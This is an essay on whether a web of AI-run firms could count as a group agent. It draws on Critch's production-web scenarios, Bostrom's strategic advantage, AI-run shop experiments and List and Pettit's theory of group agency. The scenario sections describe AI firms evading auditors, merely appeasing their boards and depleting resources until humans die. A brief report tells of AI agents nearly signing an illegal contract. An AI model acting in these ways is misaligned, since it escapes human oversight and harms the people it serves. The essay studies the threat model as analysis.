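# Group agency and strategic advantage in a web of AI-run firms

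## What is the worry about a web of AI-run firms?

Discussions of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often focus on a single AI system that becomes far more capable than any rival, escapes its makers and takes over. In another kind of scenario, humanity ends up powerless or extinct without any person or AI system planning it. Companies hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems, including management decisions, until people direct little of what the companies do. These AI-run firms trade with one another faster than banks and regulators can follow. At some point no human, state or firm can direct or stop the whole arrangement, even though each firm is only carrying on its own business.

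It is natural to say of such an outcome that the AIs have gained the upper hand, but it is much less clear what this means, because a web of firms that only trade with one another has no head office or common management. Philosophers use "agent" for a system that has some picture of how things are, has goals, and can act on that picture to pursue them. Some groups of people seem to qualify. A company or a court, for example, can hold a view and carry out a decision in its own name, over and above its members. Whether a web of firms could do the same is a question in the philosophy of group agency, and much of what people say about losing control to AI assumes an answer.

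### The production web

The standard version of the scenario is a story. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells it several times over with different details and calls the companies in it the production web. ("Multipolar" is the field's word for a future with several AI-enabled powers, as opposed to a "unipolar" future with one.)

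The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing tech companies use it to build "management assistant" software. The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also run their staff directly, and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management jobs at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

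The most automated companies now close more deals than the rest, and close them faster. They begin to trade heavily among themselves, forming a web that covers materials, real estate, construction, utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need no input from companies outside the web. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

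In the feared scenario, each firm aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production in its sector. Its real objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that was tuned for good business results when the software was new. To avoid waiting for human-run banks, the firms switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts offer little help because antitrust policy relies on a consumer welfare standard, and it is hard to show harm to consumers when goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time people are certain that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the firms' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then have no reason to appease anyone, and they deplete farmland, drinking water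 and eventually oxygen until humans cannot survive.

Critch describes how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Some steps in the story are more plausible than others. Firms have often adopted software because their rivals did. The owners' loss of control is harder to accept, since the boards still exist and have the formal power to give orders. Critch and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagree about whether firms could end up in the same place if their software served their owners faithfully.

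Two further versions change who does what. In version 1b, coding assistants automate the engineers first, companies use the assistants to build automated negotiators, and the management software arrives later as a product of the web itself. Version 1c removes what looks like the weakest part of the original, the passive banks and regulators. Some banks automate and keep pace with the transactions, and governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. When people appeal for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end the same way, with automation rising, human control falling, and the competitive pressure to produce continuing.

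In a fast version, 1d, the firms are decentralised autonomous organisations, meaning businesses that software runs through automatic contracts. After about a year, three of them are covering the Earth with factories that build factories. One pulls ahead, and to avoid a conflict the three agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each fortifies its own sector in case of a later war with the others, so the firms are still rivals when humanity is defeated.

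Each version describes what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one with a strong tendency to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the person who walks in front and picks the route may change several times on the way. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. He suspects the same of the production web, where reforming or shutting down individual companies might achieve nothing and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

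The example fits the web imperfectly. The walkers have all agreed to go to the restaurant, and any of them could say where they are headed, but no firm in the story is aiming at human extinction. On Critch's account, a control loop keeps the firms on course, correcting departures from a path as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. Competition rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including human workers, whether management is automated before or after engineering. Critch finds the same structure in an arms race. Two countries deter each other with threats of annihilation, one warning system malfunctions, and everyone dies, with or without human officers in the chain of command. He does not think all such processes are bad, and he declines to call them agents because he thinks this would confuse more than it helped.

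Critch allows two explanations of the catastrophe. In the first, many agents destroyed humanity by their combined behaviour, each playing a significant part and none the main one. In the second, competitive pressure produced processes that first took control away from humans and then drove them extinct. He regards them as compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the same body. The web itself does not act in either explanation.

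### An advantage needs a holder

The usual vocabulary for AI taking over the world comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed it for a single AI project rather than a web of firms. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether one machine intelligence project might get so far ahead of its competitors that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority, mainly in technology, great enough "to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

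Bostrom's reasoning about when this would happen also treats an advantage as one project's lead over its rivals. The size of that lead depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from human-level to vastly superhuman machine intelligence. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it takes decades, many projects may advance together with none ever far enough ahead. To estimate the likely gaps, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the superpowers raced in the twentieth century, and finds that the nearest rival trailed the leader by between one and 60 months. In the production web, by contrast, the firms advance together and humanity falls behind. Bostrom also expects an AI system to keep a lead better than a human organisation could, because its parts need not have preferences that conflict with those of the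 whole. The web differs here too, because its firms compete with one another.

Bostrom's other term is the singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. In *Superintelligence*, a project with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to suppress its competitors and form one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) lists two of a singleton's powers: it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world full of independent agents pursuing separate goals. One might even form without anybody founding it, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, or if a self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere. An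 argument that the production web is a singleton would have to show that it can solve global coordination problems, which Bostrom requires of every singleton. He counts dangerous arms races among these problems, and three factory-builders arming against one another do not look like an agency that has solved that one.

Later definitions also refer to a single agent. The EA Forum's community encyclopaedia assigns the advantage to "an agent" in its entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, and its entry on the singleton requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, under which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. In its multipolar scenario, the agents stall before any of them gets that far. Taken literally, these definitions imply that nobody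 in the production web has a decisive strategic advantage, even though humanity loses everything.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes AIs that compete for customers and investors much as corporations do, with none strong enough to seize control alone or in a coalition. Bostrom doubts that this balance would last without a state powerful enough to enforce the law. He offers seventeenth-century Europe as a less attractive comparison, in which human populations would be like small principalities that seek safety beside a strong neighbour. He still worries that some AI or alliance could break the balance, whereas in Critch's story the oxygen can run out even if the balance holds.

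### Who would have the upper hand?

There are three questions to settle. Is the web itself an agent, in addition to the firms that make it up? Can it hold an advantage over humanity, or can only its firms do that? And can it intend anything, such as to remove humans from control?

The danger does not depend on whether the web of firms is a group agent. If the story came true, people would die of thirst either way. But group agency does affect whether "the AIs have the upper hand" describes a party that holds an advantage and can decide how to use it. A gardener may be right that the weeds have the upper hand, but the weeds can't make such a decision. If the web is like the weeds, it makes no sense to ask what it wants, offer it terms or threaten it. People can only deal with the firms or the conditions under which they compete. If the web is more like a company, it could choose whether to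 use its position, and someone might bargain with it.

Intention matters in a similar way. An intention guides what an agent does next, so an agent that intends to push humans aside will look for another route when the first one fails. An agent that only foresees the harm as a by-product of making steel has no such reason to persist in causing it. In Critch's story the loss of farmland and water appears to be a by-product for every firm, yet it is as hard to avert as if someone intended it. This makes it tempting to credit the web with a purpose, so whether that word applies needs checking.

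### AI-run firms in late 2026

Among real businesses with public results, those closest to Critch's firms are very small. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run an automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, as described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Can Claude run a small shop?* The shop lost money, partly because staff goaded the model into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Newer models did better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this to better tools and to making the model follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, installed as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about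 80 per cent after it was installed, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of it. The two agents were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law has banned since 1958, until an employee warned them. Humans still stocked the shelves and had to check every purchase.

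Andon Labs has since moved on to businesses open to the public. In Stockholm it gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café. In May 2026 PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, but by November the café was logging fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food to avoid waste, and that lunchtime customers were walking out. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the company's San Francisco shop, run by an agent called Luna, had after five months spent nearly $40,000 of its $100,000 budget and taken in about $20,000, roughly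 what the AI itself cost. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees little purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup. The firing was also less autonomous than that headline suggests. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) recounts that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, that Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy until the lab prompted it to look, and that human staff then reviewed its recommendation and carried it out. The shop isn't part of anything like a web either, since it sells to people who walk in and, according to one employee, buys many of its goods through Amazon. The detail closest to Critch's story comes from etailment, which reports that Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, was pleased with how kindly Luna treats its staff but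 also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

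## What makes a group an agent?

In everyday speech, people treat companies, courts and states as agents. They say that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, or that the Catholic Church is committed to certain values, though they may be referring only to the managers or the clergy. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such statements are sometimes literally true, and that some groups are real agents that cannot be reduced to their individual members and what those members believe and prefer. List and Pettit also accept methodological individualism, the doctrine that explanations of the social world should ultimately refer to individual people. These two views are hard to hold together, and many critics attack List and Pettit on this point.

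### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List splits the usual definition of an agent into three conditions: an agent has beliefs, has goals, and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there to get it. The conditions don't include emotions or moral reasoning, which adult humans also have. List thinks that animals, robots and organised groups can be agents too.

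The conditions still exclude many systems. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, finds it implausible to call the plant an agent, because it copes with only one small kind of change, in the angle of the sun. Pettit contrasts it with a simple robot whose only goal is to set the objects on a table upright. The robot scans the table for glasses, cups and bottles lying on their sides. When it finds one, it has to adjust to the object's size, shape, distance and direction, then roll to it, grip it and lift it. Its sensors register a particular bottle and where it is, and that representation guides what the robot does next. Poor lighting may mislead the robot, or it may knock a bottle onto the floor, but it is still an agent because Pettit requires only that a system form its beliefs and act on its goals reliably under normal conditions.

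An agent has to keep pursuing its goals as its situation changes. Pettit adds that a group must also be able to do this as members leave, newcomers replace them, and those who stay change their minds. Throughout, the group needs a settled basis for updating its attitudes when circumstances change, which Pettit, borrowing from decision theory, calls a kinematics. He requires both kinds of robustness only in the range of situations that the group's procedures equip it to handle, so a bakery chain need not have an answer to what it would do in a war.

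### Prices, rescues and companies

Many things that people bring about together do not meet this standard. When thousands of people buy and sell a commodity, their separate decisions set a price. We can call this aggregate agency. Many agents produce one effect, but none of them needs to be aiming at it, and most have never heard of one another.

What Pettit calls shared agency requires much more. In his example, people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. It is plain to everyone that the others have noticed too and also want to save the child. Nobody is able or willing to attempt the rescue alone, but there is an obvious plan, which is to form a human chain into the water, and anyone who starts on it can count on enough others to join. They form the chain and save the child. They have acted together, with a common aim and a common plan, yet Pettit denies that they have become a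 group agent, because they had a plan for this rescue but no higher-level plan for making further plans. One can guess what such helpful people would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge, but nothing about the group itself settles the answer.

A company's founders set it up to pursue certain goals in circumstances they could not foresee, and its procedures settle who decides what when something unexpected happens. So it is roughly settled how the company would respond if a supplier failed. List draws the line between group agents and other groups in much the same place. Pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and neither do workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, even though the strikers and villagers produce an effect together and may share intentions. A company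 often acts through joint actions like these, but joint action alone does not turn people into a company.

### The discursive dilemma

A company needs beliefs to act on, but its directors may disagree about what is true. They could vote on each question and take the majority's answer as the company's. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that people could organise themselves as a single agent in this way. Pettit thinks this cannot work in general, because of a problem he calls the discursive dilemma.

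Suppose three directors are considering a new factory. They vote on whether demand will grow, whether the company can build in time, and whether both are true.

| | Demand will grow | We can build in time | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. A expects demand to grow but thinks the factory will be late, while C thinks the factory will be on time but demand won't grow. Both correctly conclude from their own opinions that the two claims aren't both true. But a company that adopted all three majority views would contradict itself. It would believe that demand will grow and that it can build in time, but deny that both are true.

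Pettit generalised this from a puzzle about courts. Two legal scholars, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, noticed that a panel of judges can reach opposite verdicts in the same case depending on whether the judges vote on the separate legal issues or on the verdict itself. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit finds the same ambiguity in the ideal of deciding public questions by debate. When the members of a group all agree that certain premises determine a conclusion, they can debate the premises and then each vote on the conclusion, or they can vote on the premises and let the result settle the conclusion. The three directors would reject the factory under one method and approve it under the other.

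Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that avows purposes, even one that tries to avoid it by rarely voting on connected questions. For example, a board might agree in January that demand will grow and in March that it can build in time. By June its record commits it to a conclusion that most directors reject, and it has to choose between the record and the majority. In Pettit's view, groups with purposes are bound to resolve this by reasoning at the level of the group, instead of leaving each member to be consistent alone.

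### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and a better rule would avoid the trouble. List and Pettit proved a theorem in 2002 that excludes a very large class of rules. A rule here is any method that takes each member's judgements on a set of connected propositions and returns a set of judgements for the group. The set has to include at least two independent propositions, the claim that both hold, and the denial of each of these. No rule can then meet all of the following conditions:

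- **Universal domain:** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** All members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap their opinions.
- **Systematicity:** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the members judge about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.
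- **Collective rationality:** The group's judgements are complete, meaning that it accepts either each proposition or its denial. They are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. And they are deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts anything on the agenda that follows from what it already accepts.

The directors' votes are enough to prove this for a board of three. Two directors accept that demand will grow, two accept that the company can build in time, and two accept that these are not both true. By anonymity, it doesn't matter which two accept each proposition, so systematicity requires the board to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness forces it to accept that demand will not grow, that the company cannot build in time, and that both are true, which is also a contradiction.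 The board cannot avoid this by forbidding these votes, because universal domain requires it to allow them.

The proof does not depend on how large a majority the board requires, or on how many members it has, as long as there are at least two. If the board required unanimity, for instance, it would avoid contradicting itself only by having no view on any of the three questions. For a larger board, suppose that two of five directors accept both claims, one accepts only that demand will grow, one accepts only that the company can build in time, and one accepts neither. Each claim then has three supporters, and three directors deny that both hold, so the proof works as before.

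To be an agent, a group must therefore give up at least one of the conditions. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) retrace how List and Pettit consider each one. A group could do without universal domain if its members' views happened to be aligned, meaning that the members could sit in a row where, on every question, everyone who answers yes is to one side of everyone who answers no. With an odd number of members, every majority then includes the person in the middle, so the majority's views are that person's views and are consistent. The three directors cannot be seated this way. List and Pettit accept that some groups are aligned but expect disagreement to persist in most, even on a panel of experts with no conflicts of interest.

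List and Pettit are also reluctant to relax collective rationality. They think that an agent generally has to make up its mind on the main issues before it, though the United Nations Security Council often avoids forming a judgement. They find inconsistency even less attractive in a group that seeks to act. Dropping anonymity suits a dictatorship, or a group that has different members form its judgements on different questions, though the second arrangement also gives up systematicity. They conclude that the best way out is to drop systematicity.

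### Views that most members reject

Without systematicity, the group's answer to one question can depend on its answers to others. Pettit's simplest procedure for this is a straw vote. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes. If it is, they adopt it provisionally. If it isn't, they find the smallest set of conflicting votes and discuss which to give up.

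On the factory question, the directors accept the first two results without difficulty, but their vote on whether both claims hold contradicts those results. They must then conclude that demand will not grow, that they cannot build in time, or that both claims hold despite the latest vote. If they cannot agree, Pettit says, they will have failed as a group and might have to dissolve.

However they settle it, the company ends up with a view that most of the directors voted against. If they keep the first two results, the company's position is that both claims hold, although only one director in three believes it. Discussion may persuade the others, but it may not. Director A can still privately believe that the factory will be late while signing contracts for a company whose position is that it will be on time. This is what List and Pettit mean when they write that a group can have a mind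 of its own.

The members could organise the correction in many other ways. They could set up a committee to check their votes for conflicts, and even let it decide how to resolve them. Or the committee could work out the consistent combinations of views in advance and let the members choose among them. For the factory there are four: both claims hold, only the one about demand holds, only the one about building holds, or neither does. The choice of method can matter a great deal. A cruder board might resolve every conflict by discarding the latest vote, which would keep it consistent but give power to whoever sets the agenda. If these directors had voted on "both hold" before they voted on the building schedule, they would have had to conclude that they could not build in time.

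### How members fix the group's view

List and Pettit hold that the attitudes and actions of a group agent supervene on the contributions of its members, which means that the group's attitudes and actions cannot differ unless the members' contributions do. If two companies have identical procedures, and their members vote, argue and act in exactly the same way, the two companies cannot hold different views. Spiegel (2026) quotes this supervenience claim in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* in order to dispute it. List and Pettit reject the idea of an extra collective force, such as Rousseau's general will, that acts on a group from above.

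But the members' contributions determine the group's views only when taken together. Suppose the board uses its votes on the two separate claims to decide whether both hold. With the votes in the table, the company concludes that they do. If Director A then comes to deny that demand will grow, and nothing else changes, the company rejects that claim and concludes that the two do not both hold. Yet the directors' own opinions on whether both claims hold are the same as before, with B in favour and the others against. Those opinions alone are therefore not enough to tell which conclusion the company reached, whereas the votes on the two separate claims are.

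List and Pettit compare this to the relation between a mind and a brain. A person's thoughts depend on neurons, but other people predict what the person will do by asking what he or she believes and wants, because working it out from the neurons is hopeless. They think a company's customers and creditors are often in a similar position. They therefore describe the autonomy of group agents as epistemological, not ontological, meaning that it concerns what observers can work out and adds nothing new to the world.

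### A voice that can make promises

Consistent views are of little use to a company if nobody acts on them. Pettit's 2023 paper therefore adds an account of how a group's views come to guide its members. He distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes (which the robot also has), the members' acquiescence, a voice they authorise, a voice they construct, and the capacity for commitment.

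Acquiescence separates human group agents from ant colonies and beehives. Pettit accepts that a colony pursues goals much as a single organism does, surviving changes in food, nesting sites and enemies, but its members play their parts more or less mechanically. A flock of birds can also forage mechanically if each bird moves towards food and stays within a certain distance of its neighbours. Pettit assumes that people cannot form a group agent without knowing it, because we think of what someone does for a group as an action that the person can, in principle, answer for. The members must knowingly go along with the group, playing their own parts and accepting the right of others to play theirs.

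This is a weak requirement. In one sense, a climber who knows that mountains are dangerous risks her health intentionally, even though she would rather not. In the same sense, a worker who only wants his wages takes part intentionally in the company's activity if he foresees that his work contributes to it. His participation need not be voluntary either, since he may have taken the job to avoid starving. Pettit defines group agency throughout as something that human beings exercise, and he does not discuss the further step of applying his account to companies with hardly any human members.

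The members of a group agent go along with what some voice asks of them. In the simplest arrangement, which Pettit takes from Hobbes, they authorise one spokesperson to declare what the group wants and believes, revise this when circumstances change, and distribute the tasks. Because the members have agreed to act on these declarations, the declarations give the group its attitudes rather than report ones it already had. Pettit concedes that such a group may really be one powerful individual with many helpers. By contrast, a group that constructs its voice by a procedure such as the straw vote doesn't take its views ready-made from any one person or from a majority.

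Once a group has such a voice, it can commit itself to what it says. Pettit explains this through the excuses a speaker gives up. Someone who says she intends to come to dinner and then stays at home can plead that she misjudged her own feelings or that she later changed her mind. In Pettit's terms, she avows her intention if she speaks in a way that gives up the first excuse, and pledges it if she gives up both. Every statement a group makes of its attitudes is an avowal, because its voice forms its mind instead of describing it, and so the group cannot misread its own mind. A group can also pledge its intentions, because the benefits of being known to keep its word give it a reason to stick to them. It can't pledge its beliefs, which have to follow the evidence, or its desires, which depend on whether their objects stay attractive.

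A company can sign a contract, and be sued for breaking it, because it can commit itself. In Pettit's view, the other four elements are strictly enough to make a group an agent, but any group that has them will inevitably be able to commit itself too. Without this capacity, it probably could not do what people set up groups to do, such as deal with creditors, customers and workers. Pettit calls such groups persons, following Hobbes, for whom a person is anything that can represent itself to others and invite them to rely on it. He distinguishes this functional sense from personhood as a moral status.

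### Are group agents real?

A sceptic could accept all of this as a description of how people organise themselves and still insist that only the people are agents. List replies that we cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups without treating them as agents. He adds that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we are provisionally justified in believing that it really has that property. He concludes that we are provisionally justified in believing that some groups really are agents.

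List supports the first premise with examples from social science. Economists model the firm as a rational agent that maximises profit, and he suggests that a firm may fit the model better than any human being does. During the Cold War, scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List bases the second premise on how science works in general. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them, and he sees no reason to apply a stricter standard to groups. He calls the justification provisional because our best theories may change. The argument does not extend to groups that nobody needs to treat as agents, such as the pedestrians on a street. A company with internal quarrels still counts as an agent so long as treating it as one remains indispensable for explaining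 what it does.

*Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (Pettit, 2014) rejects three ways of denying that groups are really agents. The first treats statements about group agency as metaphors, which makes group agents expressive fictions. The second treats group agents as pragmatic fictions, because the agency that people ascribe to a group belongs in the first place to one or more particular individuals. A company that merely does what its owner wants seems to fit this description, and Pettit's own concession about groups with a single spokesperson comes close to it. The third treats group agents as theoretical fictions, on the grounds that social theory can manage without them. This third view most directly challenges List, whose first premise is that social theory cannot manage without group agents.

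### What the critics dispute

Alexander and Morley dispute the argument that the impossibility theorem leads to irreducible groups, meaning groups that nobody can explain in terms of their members. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that no group can satisfy all the theorem's conditions. Most groups have members with varied opinions and need consistent views, so most must give up either anonymity or systematicity. A group that gives up systematicity is irreducible, so irreducible group agents could be very common. Alexander and Morley reject the assumption that a group without systematicity is irreducible.

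The factory example shows why their objection has force. If the company decides to build because majorities accepted each of the two claims, and the directors had agreed to let those votes settle the matter, this fully explains the decision and involves only the directors, their opinions and the procedure they adopted. The explanation is more complicated than a count of votes on the factory itself, but for Alexander and Morley "irreducible" has to mean more than "difficult to reduce".

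Alexander and Morley also doubt that real groups meet the conditions, or that groups in general ought to. They examined how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgements, and argue that it can violate each condition in ways easily explained by looking at the individuals involved. Anonymity fails in many other groups too, since few people would expect a company, a church or a state to give every member equal weight. Alexander and Morley allow that irreducible group agents may be possible, but think it is now up to those who believe in them to show that any actual group is one.

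A defender can reply that List and Pettit claimed less than this objection supposes. If the autonomy of groups is epistemological, it doesn't matter that a researcher with access to a board's deliberations can reconstruct its decisions afterwards, because a supplier without that access still has to predict what the company will do. Alexander and Morley anticipate this reply and consider it uninteresting, because on this reading a group agent is only something that people lack the time and resources to explain in terms of individuals. The objection seriously weakens the claim of irreducibility but does much less damage to the conditions of agency, since a board whose every step we can explain still forms views, has goals and acts on them.

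In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a review of the 2011 book, Sugden (2012) observes that the aggregation of judgements is central to the book's account of group agency. His title raises another doubt, because the theorem is a problem for groups only if an agent must have complete and consistent views, and human beings, who are certainly agents, often have neither. List and Pettit knew of the claim that inconsistency in a democratic body need not be bad, but were unconvinced. They have a good point about decisions, because a company cannot both build the factory and not build it. But the example of the robot that sometimes knocks over bottles suggests that an agent only has to be reliable. If so, a company with some contradictions in its records could perhaps still be an agent, provided they did not affect much of what it did.

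Other critics hold that only individuals act. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig analyses statements about what people do together without adding a group agent. On his account, "we carried the piano upstairs" means that each of us, and nobody else, was an agent of the same event of carrying. He treats institutions similarly. When a spokesperson makes an announcement, rules that people accept make it count as the institution's, but the speaker is a person.

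Spiegel reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary anthropology. She relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that early humans survived by learning to pursue common goals, such as hunting an antelope, with each hunter knowing their own role and the others'. Tomasello contrasts this with people who run to the same shelter in a storm, each for their own sake, and with chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together but then each try to keep the whole catch. In Spiegel's view, all these cases involve only individuals who coordinate, in simpler or more complicated ways. She uses "synchronise" to mean coming to share at least the intention of belonging to a certain group. On this view, talk of what a group believes or wants is a convenient abbreviation.

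Spiegel examines each of List and Pettit's arguments and finds that none establishes that group agents exist. She accepts that treating a company as one agent can be simpler, but says this is a practical advantage for the observer and doesn't prove that anything exists. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more simply than the movements of its particles do, yet physicists can derive them from the statistics of those movements. Spiegel thinks that better research, with help from AI, may one day do the same for groups. On the theorem, she asks why a group that cannot combine its members' views should count as having a mind of its own, when it could equally be said to have failed to become a group. Its members may also simply accept some result, as people in fact do, or loosen the conditions until they find a result that most of them endorse. She finds the comparison with the brain misleading,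 because we have independent reasons to believe in minds. List and Pettit also argue that we need group agents to hold groups responsible, and she replies that a penalty on a company always falls on individuals.

Spiegel's comparison with gases also counts against her view. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its particles, and they don't conclude that gases have no temperature. By the same reasoning, explaining a company's decisions in terms of its directors would not show that the company makes no decisions. Her objection is stronger against the idea that a group agent is something additional, to which one could assign beliefs or blame after accounting for every member. List and Pettit meant their supervenience thesis to rule this out, although their phrase about groups with minds of their own suggests it.

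Much of the theory survives even if these critics are right. Suppose "the company decided to build" is only shorthand for what individuals did. The shorthand is useful because those individuals had a procedure for reaching a common view, accepted the result even if they disagreed, and could be expected to do the same next time. There is no comparable shorthand for the people on the beach once the child is safe, and still less for the buyers and sellers in a market. Someone who believes that only individuals act can therefore use List and Pettit's conditions to tell which groups it makes sense to talk to, bargain with or sue.

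## Does a web of competing firms meet those conditions?

A web of AI-run firms has no board that votes and no office that issues orders, so it can't form views the way a company does. It might still have views in some other way, since the definition of an agent doesn't require a board. The best argument that the web is an agent starts with prices, because every firm watches them and acts on them.

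### Prices as a picture of the world

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) traces what happens when a tin mine closes. A few traders know about the closure and buy their tin elsewhere. The price rises, and firms that use tin make do with less or switch to a substitute. That raises the price of the substitute, and the effect spreads until the shortage has changed what thousands of businesses do, though hardly any of them know why. The whole "acts as one market", in Hayek's words, because its members' limited fields of vision overlap enough to pass the information along.

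This resembles the way Pettit's robot registers a fallen bottle and adjusts to it. Hayek makes a similar comparison with a mind. He argues that even a planner who knew everything about a small economy wouldn't review all the facts after each change, but would attach a number to every scarce resource and adjust by the numbers. Prices let many people coordinate their plans in much the same way, and he thinks it just conceivable that a single mind with all their information would have reached the same result.

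But a price leaves out a great deal. The price of tin rises in the same way whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin, and Hayek thinks it an advantage that buyers don't need to know which. That is true for a firm that only wants to buy tin. The difference matters for a system that is supposed to cope with the shortage, because there is a mine to reopen only in the first case. A firm that knows about the mine and expects to make money from it may well reopen it, but what that firm knows never gets into the price.

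Hayek's main argument against central planning was that nobody ever has all the relevant facts together. He accuses the economist Joseph Schumpeter of forgetting this when he wrote that consumers, in valuing finished goods, also value the means of producing them. Hayek replies that one valuation follows from the other only for a mind that holds both, along with the facts about supply. The same is true of a web of firms. If one firm knows that a river is running dry and another knows that a planned factory will need the river, it follows that the factory will fail, but nobody has drawn that conclusion. A single company with both facts in its minutes would at least have a procedure for putting them together.

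### Arbitrage and the straw vote

Prices can be inconsistent with one another, as the directors' votes on the factory were. Suppose a tonne of steel trades for 2 units of energy, a unit of energy for 3 computer chips, and a tonne of steel for 5 chips. The first two rates imply that a tonne of steel is worth 6 chips, not 5. A trader can therefore buy a tonne of steel for 5 chips, swap it for 2 units of energy, and sell those for 6 chips. Repeating these trades, which economists call arbitrage, pushes up the price of steel in chips and pushes down the other two rates until the trades earn no profit. Arbitrage removes inconsistencies among prices somewhat as Pettit's straw vote does among a board's views, but it doesn't need a meeting.

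A standard theorem in finance describes exactly what arbitrage can achieve. Suppose there are finitely many possible future states of the world, and each asset is described by what it pays in each state. Nobody can get something for nothing by trading if, and only if, a single set of positive numbers, one for each state, explains every price. An asset's price is then the sum of its payments, each multiplied by the number for that state. If we ignore interest, the numbers add up to 1, as probabilities do. So prices that leave no room for arbitrage are prices that one person with consistent beliefs could have set. This counts in the web's favour, because a board that takes majority votes has no such guarantee.

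The theorem doesn't show that anybody holds those beliefs. Suppose one contract pays 1 if there is a drought, another pays 1 if there isn't, and arbitrage brings their prices to 0.35 and 0.65. Every trader may think a drought is 25 per cent likely and still pay 0.35 because money will be worth more to them in a drought, so the price need not match anyone's estimate of the probability. And if there are too few kinds of asset to cover all the states, many sets of probabilities fit the same prices, and nothing in the market determines which set to treat as its beliefs.

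The theorem also assumes that anyone can trade any amount without cost, and it doesn't show how prices reach the point where no arbitrage remains. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) points out that economists often just assume a related claim, that arbitrage brings an economy back to equilibrium, where supply matches demand. He argues that arbitrageurs must differ at least in what they know, and that once they differ, someone has to prove that their trading leads back to equilibrium. He adds that the usual model doesn't specify who changes prices, because every participant takes them as given.

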